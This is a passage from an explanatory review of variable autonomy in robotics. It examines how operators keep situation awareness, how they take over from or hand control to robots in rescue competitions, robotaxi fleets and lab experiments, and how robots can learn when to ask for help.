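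In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the criticism and continued to warn designers against applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They had other evidence for their doubts. Their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes four studies in nuclear simulators. In one, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 cases in the data where operators had probably fallen out of the loop. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

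In another of the four studies, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or how participants handled failures. But most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated system.

The talk also gives reason to doubt that researchers can rank the automation of real work at all. Experts had classified six nuclear scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting and timing what the automatic systems did, but they could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. The same problem applies to a robot that can separately automate driving, gripping and searching, though not to one with two modes and one button.

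Endsley cites accidents as evidence that experts also fall out of the loop. She counted such problems in 58% of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. Accident records can show that this happens to trained crews, but not how often it happens or how many accidents the same automation prevented.

The dispute is least settled for experienced crews who work together and know their equipment well. Many robot operators don't fit that description. The plant workers who drove robots at Fukushima, for example, were briefly trained and more like the laboratory participants. Designers of rescue robots would therefore be unwise to rely on the reassuring results from nuclear crews.

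### Giving operators the information they need

All 16 people interviewed by Senaratne and colleagues agreed that the situation awareness operators need changes during a mission. Operators need more when the terrain is difficult, people are in danger or they have more robots to look after. They usually need less when a capable robot is driving itself in familiar surroundings.

Senaratne and colleagues therefore compare the awareness an operator has with the awareness the situation requires. Too little awareness leads to late, missed or mistaken actions. Too much could tire the operator for no benefit, although the interviewees gave no specific examples. A switch from autonomy to teleoperation can instantly raise the awareness required, but the operator may need much longer to reach it.

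To manage this, ten interviewees regularly scanned their screens or looked up at the robot to keep an overview. Six slowed down or dealt with one task at a time, so they needed less situation awareness, but this delayed the mission. Some stopped one robot while they rescued another, because switching between two robots in trouble could mean losing both.

Eleven of the interviewees had systems that used sounds to signal problems. These helped when the operator was looking elsewhere, but not in noisy places, and people began to ignore them if there were too many. Some operators wanted short spoken messages, such as a drone announcing that it was returning because its battery was low. Nine interviewees wanted to be able to ask a robot why it was doing something. An explanation would help with confusion like that caused by the motionless aircraft-parts robot, though it might take too long in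 an emergency.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) makes a similar case about aircraft. It argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the display shows the crew what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when automation performs as designed.

Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested a display that interprets the robot's surroundings for the operator. Participants guided a robot through a mock disaster site to look for victims, and could switch between teleoperation and a planned autonomous route at any time. They also compared pairs of rotated objects throughout. Each person did two five-minute trials in slightly different layouts.

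In both trials, the screen showed a map, the camera picture and radiation readings. In one trial, it also showed scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity (such as personal belongings on the ground), radiation, and noise in the laser scanner's measurements. A sound played whenever a score rose. The noise score is particularly useful for variable autonomy because the operator can use it to tell when the robot may soon be unable to navigate by itself.

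With the scores, participants switched the level of autonomy sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040). They also reported less workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own awareness (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims, do better on the rotated objects or reach the end of the route more often.

These results are encouraging but uncertain. The analysis included only 14 of the 16 participants. One of the two excluded people had refused to use the autonomous mode because she did not trust robots, so the findings may not apply to operators like her. Ruan and colleagues also made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Under a strict correction, which would require p to be below about 0.004, none of the differences would be significant.

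It is also unclear whether the scores improved awareness, because the researchers asked participants how much they trusted their awareness but did not test its accuracy with questions during the mission. Participants had learned in training to consider teleoperation when the situation changed, so the warning sound alone might have made them switch sooner. Some waited for the three-second sound to finish before switching, so a vibrating joystick might have prompted them faster.

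Roldán and colleagues had 24 people monitor recorded missions in which two drones looked for fires and followed an intruder, and used questions to test their awareness. Awareness was better in virtual reality than on a conventional screen, and workload was no higher. The virtual reality versions also added sound and vibration, which may account for some of the improvement. Software that estimated how important each drone was at a given moment, and how much danger it was in, made no significant difference. The participants did not have to control a drone, so the experiment did not test whether better awareness would help them take over.

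Designers could also change the task so that operators have a reason to stay informed. Schuster and Jentsch (2013), in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, suggest giving people and robots tasks that depend on each other. For example, a person and a robot might watch different rooms of the same building, so that what one sees affects what the other should look for. The person then learns about the robot's situation while doing the job. If they watched separate buildings, talking to the robot would be a distraction. Schuster and Jentsch did not test this idea, and it would use some of the attention that autonomy is supposed to free, especially for an operator with several robots.

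Variable autonomy itself gives the operator more to keep track of. Two of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed had used a simulated rescue robot that could change its own level of autonomy. They said this sometimes required more awareness, because they had to notice each change and decide whether it was a good one.

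## What do people add when the environment is uncertain?

Giving a robot more autonomy can reduce the operator's workload and compensate for a poor view, but human adaptability is the reason to return some control to the operator. According to Reinmund and colleagues, variable autonomy appealed to roboticists as early as the 1970s, partly for its promised flexibility in changing and hostile places. The claim is that people handle novelty, incomplete information and changing goals better than robots do.

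According to Contreras and colleagues, one reason robots might handle uncertain environments less well than people is that an autonomous system depends on its prior knowledge. A robot that learned by copying demonstrations, for example, often works only in surroundings like those it trained in. They also found that most research on variable autonomy for mobile robots with arms took place in known environments, although the need for it is greatest in uncertain ones.

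Adaptability combines several abilities, and a person or a robot can have some of them without the others:

- recognising an unfamiliar situation, such as fog that a laser scanner registers as a solid obstacle;
- recovering a stuck robot, for example by backing it out of a gap and trying another angle;
- revising the goal, as when ten minutes remain and nobody has searched one wing of the building;
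- judging risk, such as whether a possible survivor justifies driving onto a floor that may collapse;
- talking to people, including victims, rescuers and bystanders.

Disaster deployments seem to offer some support for the claim, since operators have mostly teleoperated the robots. At the World Trade Center in 2001, people chose the robots' routes and searched the video for human remains, and the robots could do neither. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an operator used a robot's arm to shift its weight and stop it from tipping over on a staircase. But operators didn't use the autonomous functions that the Fukushima robots had, which Chiou and colleagues attribute to a lack of trust, so human control doesn't prove that a robot would have failed alone. Robotics competitions are better evidence because the teams had a strong incentive to use whatever worked.

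### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In the 2015 finals of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) Robotics Challenge, each team had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks in a mock urban setting, including opening a door and turning a valve. The radio link always carried a little data, but only occasionally enough for detailed images.

A team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida came second with a closely teleoperated humanoid robot. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the robot relied on people to locate objects in its sensor data. This slowed it down, because the operators had to wait through several communication blackouts before they could help.

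People also rescued attempts that were going wrong. According to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey of the field, operators could guide a robot through a failure to finish a complex task. These operators were far from typical users, however. Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, describe teams of highly trained people who analysed the robot's data together and gave commands at many levels, from the angle of one joint to where the robot should walk.

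### One supervisor underground

DARPA's next large robotics competition, the Subterranean Challenge, allowed each team only one human supervisor for all its robots. The final took place on 23 September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course with tunnel, cave and urban sections. The robots had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that represented survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres.

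Team MARBLE came third with 18 points. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a detailed log of the team's run. Apart from launching the four robots, the supervisor took direct control five times, for 18 minutes in total. Two of these interventions led to eight points. In one, the supervisor drove a legged robot through a narrow corridor into a small cavern. The planning software used cautious settings for the robots' width and height, which kept them out of some tight spaces. In the other, the supervisor spent ten minutes driving a robot through fog and then let it explore the tunnel by itself.

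The supervisor also recognised objects that the software missed. Of the 18 points, 11 came from the robots' reports. The supervisor corrected the position of two more objects and found the other five in camera images. The supervisor also had to sort through 21 automatic reports of objects that the robots detected by sight. Ten were false alarms and five were repeats.

Team CERBERUS and Team CSIRO Data61 tied on 23 points, but CERBERUS won the final because it had reported its last object earlier. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the supervisor's job changed during the competition. In the first round, the supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there. By the final, the supervisor mostly assigned areas to explore and checked the robots' detections, and set individual waypoints only as a last resort.

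*CERBERUS* (2022) describes one of the earlier rounds, in which a software bug kept sending a robot home when it should have been exploring. The supervisor intervened more and more often, and after 54 minutes gave up on autonomous exploration and guided the robot by waypoints alone. The problem was in the robot's software rather than the tunnel, and a person had to recognise that the robot's behaviour no longer served the mission.

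### The same missions with and without an operator

A competition cannot show how many points the robots would have scored alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the operator's control adds, using CSIRO Data61's system on an outdoor course in Brisbane. Each of the 12 missions lasted 30 minutes, with three or four robots and 16 hidden objects. The operator could redirect or drive the robots at any time in six missions, but could only confirm or reject their detections in the other six.

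| Missions compared | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 16 (two after time ran out) |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |

Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions. Before Mission 5, the researchers added an obstacle that left only a narrow passage to part of the course. The robots got past it with an operator's help in Mission 5, but in Mission 6, without help, they stopped making progress and found only seven objects. The operator, who had to watch without intervening, said that driving a robot a short way past a chair or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough. Yet in Mission 8, on the same course, the robots found 14 objects in time without such help.

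The operator's control made little difference in most missions, but in one it doubled the number of objects found. This supports keeping a person available. That person may wait a long time before being needed, though, and people find it hardest to take over after a long wait.

The operators drove the robots for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the time, they gave directions and the robots worked out how to follow them. Much of this was revising goals. They sent robots to areas that seemed likely to contain objects, separated robots that were heading for the same place, and decided when an area needed no more searching. One operator said the software struggled with that last decision outdoors because it treated large open spaces as unexplored and kept sending robots there.

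This control increased the operators' workload. They rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher than when they only confirmed detections. They also took longer to look at a new detection, an average of 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds.

The experiment had only two operators, each of whom had taken part in about 100 earlier runs. They always did the mission with full control first, so they already knew the course in the second mission, where they confirmed the robots' detections. A person filtered out false alarms in every mission, so the results measure the value of directing and driving the robots but not of judging the images.

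### When people fail to help

Adaptability helps little when an operator lacks information about the robot or cannot communicate with it. In the Subterranean Challenge final, MARBLE's legged robots did not plan routes down stairs they first approached from the top, because their laser scanners could not scan far enough downwards. The supervisor noticed the problem and tried for more than three minutes to drive a robot down, but the connection kept dropping and the attempt failed. In Robinson's experiment, one operator realised only towards the end of a mission that the course had a third branch, which left too little time to search it properly.

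Supervisors also run out of time. MARBLE's supervisor received images of three more objects but missed them while busy with other work. A less busy person might have scored those points.

Lack of practice can make a difficult situation worse. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how an operator in the Robotics Challenge triggered the wrong motion during the team's second run. The robot also got caught on a piece of debris. The crew had never practised for this and lost a lot of time and battery power trying to free it, while its motors overheated and made the job harder. Reports from other teams also blamed operator mistakes for many of their failures. Team NimbRo planned to block dangerous commands and give operators more training, and also wanted the robot to pause by itself in unexpected situations.

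The successful supervisors had practised a great deal. CERBERUS lists 86 days of field tests in mines, caves, bunkers and other sites, and two people trained as supervisor during the last year. Results from expert competitors are therefore weak evidence of how well a briefly trained operator, like those at Fukushima, would improvise.

Better controls may reduce the need for training. Senft and colleagues built an interface for a robot arm that lets people alternate between looking around and giving short plans. For example, an operator can move the camera to find the right drawer, then tell the robot to open it, empty it and close it again. If something unexpected happens, the operator looks again and makes a new plan. Eighteen people with some programming experience used it to do complex tasks after little training, and they preferred it to more direct controls. The drawer example assumed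 a robot that could not read labels. That was a good reason to involve a person in 2021, but AI models can now read labels easily.

People can also take over when they shouldn't, so being adaptable includes recognizing when the robot is already doing well enough. One of Robinson's operators recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy and took control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. The other operator said that a bad mood had made him want to intervene more often. After watching the robots work alone, both came to trust them more, and one decided to intervene only when there was a clear reason.

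### Where robots still need people in 2026

Some tasks that needed close teleoperation in 2015 no longer do. IHMC's current humanoid, Alex, can go through doors and sort objects at several stations within tens of seconds, and its operator can largely ignore it. This is a great improvement on eight tasks in an hour. But Alex's developers have built behaviours for these tasks, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how it would cope with something new.

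Robots that run on large learned models can attempt a wider range of tasks, but they can still fail badly outside that range. A person who can take over can make such a model useful despite these failures. On tasks that Zhou and colleagues chose for their difficulty, the model rarely succeeded by itself, while people who could take over from it on a real arm succeeded in most attempts.

Machines have probably improved most at conversation. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* describes an older study in which several robots talked to passers-by in a shopping mall. The robots planned their own speech and gestures, and an operator took over in the rare cases when a customer asked an unexpected question or something blocked the way. Language models can now answer many unexpected questions. A trapped victim may also need somebody to decide whether rescuers should risk coming in, and people are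 still responsible for such decisions.

Driverless taxis are the largest test of robots in uncertain surroundings. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo has expanded to 15 US cities, and its cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for. As a company adds cities and cars, it should expect more of these situations even if each one is rare.

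Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help cars in uncertain situations. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) draws on a 2024 New York Times investigation of remote assistance at Waymo, Zoox and Cruise. Cruise, which no longer runs a taxi service, had 1.5 workers per car, and they stepped in every few kilometres. Remote workers can help without driving the vehicle themselves. In the road-works experiment *Introducing ROADS*, for example, people could plan a path for a stopped vehicle and leave the driving to its software.

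Remote staff work best when cars get into trouble at different times. Guillaud describes two occasions when many cars blocked traffic in San Francisco at once: a blackout in December 2025, and 4 July 2026, when fireworks confused the cars and traffic jams drained their batteries. A company with enough staff for an ordinary day can have far too few on days like these. Remote staff also can't recharge a flat battery, so some problems need a person on the street.

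Staff may also have to judge the condition of people they cannot touch. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes a passenger who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. Somebody had to go and check whether he was asleep or in danger, and rescuers face much the same question when they find a motionless victim in rubble.

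### How a robot can learn when to ask for help

It would be useful for a robot that needs only occasional help to request it at the right moments. In *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023), a navigation program in an environment its training had not prepared it for scored between 0.07 and 0.09 by itself and 0.929 with a few interventions from an expert.

A simple method is for the robot to estimate its chance of success and ask the operator for help when that chance is low. Contreras and colleagues describe a giant excavator that does this. It is difficult to choose the threshold for asking. In many earlier systems, designers tuned it by hand, but *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) derives it from the value of the operator's time.

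Before each attempt at a task, their software compares two costs. If the operator does the task, that costs D. If the robot tries and fails, the operator has to rescue it, which costs F. Rigter and colleagues assume that the operator always succeeds, so the comparison is:

cost of asking = D

estimated cost of trying alone = F × (1 − p − kσ)

Here p is the robot's estimated chance of success, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and k sets how optimistically the software treats that uncertainty. The robot asks for help when trying alone would carry a larger expected penalty, which happens when p + kσ is less than 1 − D/F. In the main experiments, D was 1 and F was 5, so the robot asked for help when p + kσ fell below 0.8.

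Suppose k is 1 and the robot estimates a 70% chance of getting through a doorway. If σ is 0.05, the optimistic estimate is 0.75. Trying alone would cost 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so the robot asks. If σ is 0.15, the optimistic estimate is 0.85 and the cost is only 0.75, so the robot tries.

The software calculates p from the outcomes of earlier attempts, giving more weight to those with similar sensor readings. Without any relevant experience, it sets p to 0.8 and σ to 0.35, so the robot tries alone. One failure in an identical situation lowers the optimistic estimate to well below 0.8. The robot also learns from watching the operator do the task, so it should need less help over time.

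Rigter and colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to pass through a partly closed door. In 400 attempts, it asked for help 142 times and failed 60 times, for a combined help-and-failure score of 442, where lower is better. When they instead gave the robot all 142 demonstrations at the start and no help afterwards, it failed 75 times and scored 517. They ran each method only once on the real robot, but asking selectively also scored better over repeated simulations of an arm pushing a block. In a simpler simulated task, driving through a gap, giving 130 demonstrations at the start worked about as well as asking selectively.

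The less familiar a situation is, the larger σ is and, because the formula is optimistic, the less likely the robot is to ask for help. This makes sense when a failure wastes only a few minutes, because the robot learns from trying. It would be a bad rule beside an open shaft, where a person should decide what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, handle this danger differently. Their system has four levels of autonomy, in which a person does the task, approves each action beforehand, watches and can override, or is not involved. The system learns how often people approve or override its actions in each kind of situation, and uses this to find the level with the lowest total cost. But it needs a person's permission to try a level outside those it is already allowed to use. For example, a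 car allowed to drive itself on motorways only by day and in clear weather could not try driving itself at night without permission.

Interrupting an overloaded operator is more disruptive than interrupting an idle one, so treating all interruptions as equal is another simplification. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) addresses this in a robot that feeds people. When the robot is unsure how to pick up a piece of food, its software weighs the benefit of asking the person against the predicted increase in their workload.

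After the failures in the DARPA challenges, the hardest assumption to accept is that the operator always succeeds. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot explores tunnel-like places and learns from records of 134 simulated missions. The software predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after an intervention, and it learns to ask when help is likely to be useful. The paper compares this method with a conventional alarm that sounds if the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explores nothing new for 10 seconds.

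In simulations and a study with a real robot, the learned rule made exploration more efficient and produced fewer unnecessary alerts. It helped novices without making experts perform worse. However, the software scores an intervention by the area the robot explores afterwards, so an intervention would look helpful even if the robot was about to free itself anyway.

All of these methods depend on the robot's data showing that something is wrong. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) points out that if a robot fails to detect that it needs help, its performance can deteriorate, with potentially catastrophic results. For example, software that overlooks a backpack will not prompt the operator to check it. Relying on the operator to notice problems avoids this, but it adds to the workload because the operator has to watch closely. MARBLE's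 robots missed five objects, which the supervisor found because the robots' camera images were available at the base station whether or not a robot had reported anything.

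## Does switching between levels beat staying at one?

In some experiments, people performed better when they could switch between levels of autonomy than when they had to stay at one. In the clearest of these, the researchers created separate problems for the operator and the robot at different times, which is when switching should help most. Few researchers have tested switching when problems arise on their own.

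### When switching should help

Suppose a robot has to cross a building in three stretches. The first is easy. During the second, the team leader keeps asking the operator questions, which slows down a person with a joystick but not the navigation software. In the third, glass walls confuse the laser scanner but not the operator. The times in seconds might be:

| Stretch | Operator steers | Robot drives itself | Better of the two |
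|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Operator distracted | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Scanner confused | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 220 | 240 | 180 |

An operator who starts with the joystick, hands over for the second stretch and takes control back for the third makes two switches. If each costs 5 seconds, the trip takes 190 seconds, which is 30 seconds less than under the better of the two fixed levels. In general:

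time with switching = sum of the better times + (number of switches × cost of a switch)

Switching saves time only because the operator and the robot are slowed down at different moments. If the questions came while the scanner was disrupted, the operator would need 100 seconds for that stretch and the robot 120. Steering all the way would then be as good as any other plan. Thick dust could easily slow both at once, since it can blind a camera and a laser scanner together.

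Switching must also be quick. In the example, the saving disappears if each switch adds 20 seconds, which is possible when an operator first has to work out where the robot is and what it was doing.

Somebody also has to notice that a switch is needed. Chiou (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, points out that overloaded operators may struggle to judge which level suits the situation, or even to press the button. Software could detect the problem instead, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, warn that measures of an operator's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to respond. Each stretch in the example lasts a minute or two, so control might switch only after the trouble had passed.

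The operator or robot that receives control must be able to deal with the problem. Chiou's designs for automatic switching assume this, but the thesis also describes how the assumption could fail. An operator attempting a very difficult manoeuvre makes slow progress. Software could wrongly treat this as a sign that the operator needs relief and give control to the robot, which may then get stuck or hit something.

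Switching between levels is useless when either the operator or the robot performs better throughout. This seems to have been the case in Chiou's pilot experiment, in which people took a real robot through a maze using either a joystick or autonomy, without switching. Operators with a joystick averaged 283 seconds, or 314 when a simple reaction task interrupted them more often. With autonomy, the trip took 518 seconds, or 1,154 when the researchers added noise to the laser measurements. Even the more distracted operators were much faster than the autonomous robot without added noise, so they would probably have gained little by handing over control.

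### The maze experiment

For their 2016 experiment, Chiou and colleagues replaced the reaction task with the cards showing pairs of rotated objects, a task hard enough to disrupt driving. They also moved the maze into a simulator, because changes in daylight and battery charge had made trials with the real robot harder to compare.

Twenty-four people took part, and 23 produced usable data. Each person took the robot through the maze and back three times, once using only teleoperation, once using only autonomy, and once free to switch between the two at any time. The order of the three trials varied between people.

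In one area of the maze, the researchers added random errors to the laser scanner's distance measurements, which made it harder for the robot to work out its position and avoid obstacles. In another area, they showed the operator ten cards. The robot passed through both areas on the way out and on the way back. They told operators to put the cards first and drive only if they could, and promised gift vouchers to the best performers.

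| Average result | Switching | Teleoperation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 413.6 | 429.6 | 483.9 |
| Collisions | 0.57 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Score (lower is better) | 419.2 | 453.9 | 490.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 41.4 | 47.8 | 35.2 |
| Seconds per set of cards | 39.3 | 41.7 | 39.5 |
| Errors per set of cards | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The score is the time plus 10 seconds for every collision. For teleoperation, this gives 429.6 + (10 × 2.43) = 453.9. The same calculation for switching gives 419.3, slightly different from the published score because of rounding. Switching was significantly better than both fixed levels on time and score. It also led to significantly fewer collisions than teleoperation and about as many as autonomy.

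The improvement over teleoperation was modest. With switching, people finished 16 seconds (about 4%) sooner, and more than half of their 35-point score advantage came from avoiding collisions. Under teleoperation, most collisions happened while people were trying to drive and compare objects at the same time. Switching allowed them to let the robot drive while they looked at the cards.

Chiou and colleagues added a 10-second penalty for each collision, modelled on the scoring of robot competitions, and the size of this penalty affects which fixed level looks better. Teleoperation was 54.3 seconds faster than autonomy but caused 1.82 more collisions, so autonomy would score better if the penalty were more than about 30 seconds. A collision in a nuclear plant could easily justify a penalty that large. Switching would score best under any penalty because it had both the lowest average time and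 the fewest collisions.

The autonomy trials also included a little human driving, because the experimenter told the operator to free the robot with the joystick if it got stuck in a corner. Autonomy would presumably have done worse without these rescues, so the experiment may understate how much a robot gains from having an operator who can take over.

### Why the best performance did not mean the least work

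Participants performed worst with autonomy but reported the lowest workload with it. Their workload with switching was in between, and all the differences were significant. An employer who mainly wanted to reduce the operator's workload would have kept the robot in autonomy and accepted a slower trip. Reducing workload and improving performance required different arrangements, although papers on variable autonomy usually present the two aims together.

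Chiou and colleagues suggest that deciding when to switch adds to the workload. Participants described switching as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it.

In the thesis, when people could switch levels, they spent 62.7% of the time in autonomy and 37.2% in teleoperation. Averaging the workload scores for the two levels in these proportions gives about 40, compared with the 41.4 people reported when switching. By this rough estimate, most of the extra workload compared with autonomy came from steering, and only a point or two came from deciding when to switch. People who spent more time in autonomy also reported lower workload (r = −0.446), while the number of switches had almost no relationship with workload (r = −0.016). But people chose how much to steer and how often to switch, so these correlations don't show what caused the workload.

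People showed no benefit from switching on the cards, where neither their times nor their errors differed significantly between the three arrangements. In all three, they took longer than the 33.2 seconds they averaged with no robot to look after. Chiou and colleagues conclude that just having the robot waiting slowed people down. Participants were told to put the cards first, so any benefit from switching was more likely to appear in their driving.

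Participants switched about ten times per trial on average, but one made 37 switches, briefly taking over at almost every corner because the robot seemed to be handling corners badly. Chiou reports no significant relationship between the number of switches and the time taken, but the thesis gives the correlation as −0.43, which would be just significant with 23 people, so either the correlation or the significance result seems to be wrong. If the correlation is right, people who switched more tended to finish sooner, though it would still be unclear whether the extra switches helped or better drivers switched more often.

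The burden of changing control may also shrink with practice. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a computer sometimes moved one of two arms for the assisted groups. On the first task, these groups rated mental demand 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than the unassisted group did. On the second, the gap was 0.5 to 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues attribute the early difference to learning how the computer intervened. But the second task was harder for everyone, which may have hidden some of the difference.

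### Automation that responds to the operator's performance

In the maze experiment, the operator made every decision. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested software that increased the automation when the operator seemed to need help. Their experiment is well-known evidence for changing levels, but its design makes the results hard to interpret.

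Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that the drone found, decided what to do when the ground vehicle stopped, and responded to their call sign on the radio. Meanwhile, icons on a map occasionally moved, and participants had to press a key when they noticed. The researchers used this to measure perception, the most basic part of situation awareness. They also asked questions during the mission, such as whether a particular sector contained enemy troops.

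In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In "static automation", software took over identifying targets halfway through every mission. In "adaptive automation", it did so only if the participant had scored below 50% on the four icon movements up to that point. Once started, the software ran to the end of the mission.

| Result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
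| Icon movements noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were significantly better than manual control on all three measures. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than static automation on icon movements and workload, but not on the questions. People noticed about 35% more movements with adaptive than with static automation. (One passage of the paper puts the improvement at 54%, which does not match the averages.)

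Adaptive automation helped nearly everyone, although Parasuraman and colleagues argue that it worked better because it gave help only to those who needed it. When the radio task was difficult, every participant fell short of the threshold, so the software started halfway through the mission, just as it did under static automation. When the radio task was easier, the software stayed off for three people the first time they did the mission and for one person the second time, a total of four out of 64 adaptive missions (16 people did four each).

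In the other 60 missions, participants received the same help at the same time as under static automation. The statistical results were the same when the people who did not get the help were left out. The software's decision to withhold help is therefore very unlikely to explain the better figures. The difference might be due to chance, or to something about the adaptive missions that the paper does not describe.

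The experiment also lacked a condition in which the software identified targets from the start. The "static" automation condition began with manual control and changed halfway, so only the manual condition stayed at one level throughout. The results are good evidence that automatic target identification helped these participants, but they cannot show whether changing levels is better than leaving the automation on.

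An older study of air traffic control compared switching with staying at one level. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe how Hilburn and colleagues gave military controllers software that worked out the best descent paths for aircraft. The software was available either all the time or only when traffic was heavy. Pupil size and heart-rate measurements indicated a lower workload when it was available only in heavy traffic. Using a decision aid itself takes effort, which may not be worthwhile when there are few aircraft. The participants were professionals, which strengthens the result, but the software advised people directing aircraft and did not take over a robot.

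### Experiments built to need both levels

Chiou openly designed the maze experiment so that both levels would be useful. After the pilot, Chiou recommended that researchers choose tasks that "genuinely necessitate the use of both teleoperation and autonomy", with most of the arena easy for the robot and some parts impossible without a person.

This is a reasonable way to find out whether people can take advantage of switching when an advantage exists. They might have failed by switching too late or wasting time on pointless changes. But the experiment cannot show how often a real mission offers the same advantage. In the maze, the operator and the robot each had trouble twice per trip, always while the other was free to help. If real operators get distracted mainly where the robot is also struggling, the advantage will be smaller.

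Participants in the maze also had more warning of trouble, and so a better chance to choose well, than an operator entering an unfamiliar building would. They had a complete map, and before starting they had to finish a training course with each arrangement, within a time limit and without a collision, while facing both the sensor noise and the cards. On the return trip, they had already been through the areas where the trouble occurred. Some switched in advance because they expected the cards or thought the robot was about to get stuck.

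Reinmund and colleagues found similar limits across the field. Their review of 42 papers includes 28 experiments with human operators. Eleven used students from the researchers' own universities, five used members of the research team, and one recruited people from the lead author's institution. For the other 11, including the maze experiment, the reviewers could not tell how the researchers recruited participants. Most participants in the maze experiment had experience of driving, video games or operating robots, but the paper does not say whether they were students.

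Half of the 28 experiments took place in virtual environments and half in physical ones, which were mostly artificial, such as indoor obstacle courses. Only four papers reported field tests, three in robotics competitions and one in which a robot navigated difficult terrain. Reinmund and colleagues conclude that researchers have not evaluated variable autonomy in the changeable and complex conditions that are a main reason for wanting it.

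Many of the experiments also did not test whether switching beats the best fixed level. Among the simpler experiments, in which each person tried every arrangement and the researchers varied only one thing, the review lists five that compared variable autonomy with other fixed levels and three that compared it only with teleoperation. An improvement over teleoperation doesn't show that switching is better than staying at one level, because the robot might have done just as well if it had stayed autonomous.

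Artificial tests do not necessarily exaggerate the benefit of switching. A robot that got into trouble in the maze lost some time and then continued, but one that gets stuck in a collapsed building may be lost for good, and a person who can take over at that moment could save the mission. In a later mock search-and-rescue task with a real robot, Chiou found that switching also beat teleoperation.

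### Comparisons on real robots

The robot-arm experiment by Zhou and colleagues is one of the strongest recent tests of switching. Under its "takeover" rule, which gave operators full control whenever they intervened, the AI model and operator together succeeded in 77.4% of attempts on the real arm.

This improvement must have come largely from switching control within an attempt, with the operator correcting the arm when it went wrong and the model doing the parts it could manage. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and people alone in 34.5%, so choosing the better of the two for each whole attempt could have succeeded at most 42.8% of the time, even if they never succeeded at the same attempts. Successful attempts with switching were also a little quicker, at 37.8 seconds compared with 42.4 for teleoperation and 44.8 for the model alone.

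Participants ranked the methods without knowing which was which. With the real robot arm, six of the 13 ranked takeover first and none ranked teleoperation first.

People had a great deal to add because the model was bad at these tasks. In a separate simulated test, Zhou and colleagues moved an object progressively further from its position in the model's training. The model did well by itself when the object was close to that position, but its success fell steeply as the distance grew. Operators who shared control with the model kept success high even at larger distances. The benefit of human help therefore depends heavily on how unfamiliar the task is, and a model with broader training would need less help.

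The main experiment took place in an office, but Zhou and colleagues also tested their methods with an experienced user with quadriplegia at the user's home. The user was at least as successful as with teleoperation and completed the tasks in less time. This test was closer to everyday use than most studies, although it involved only one person.

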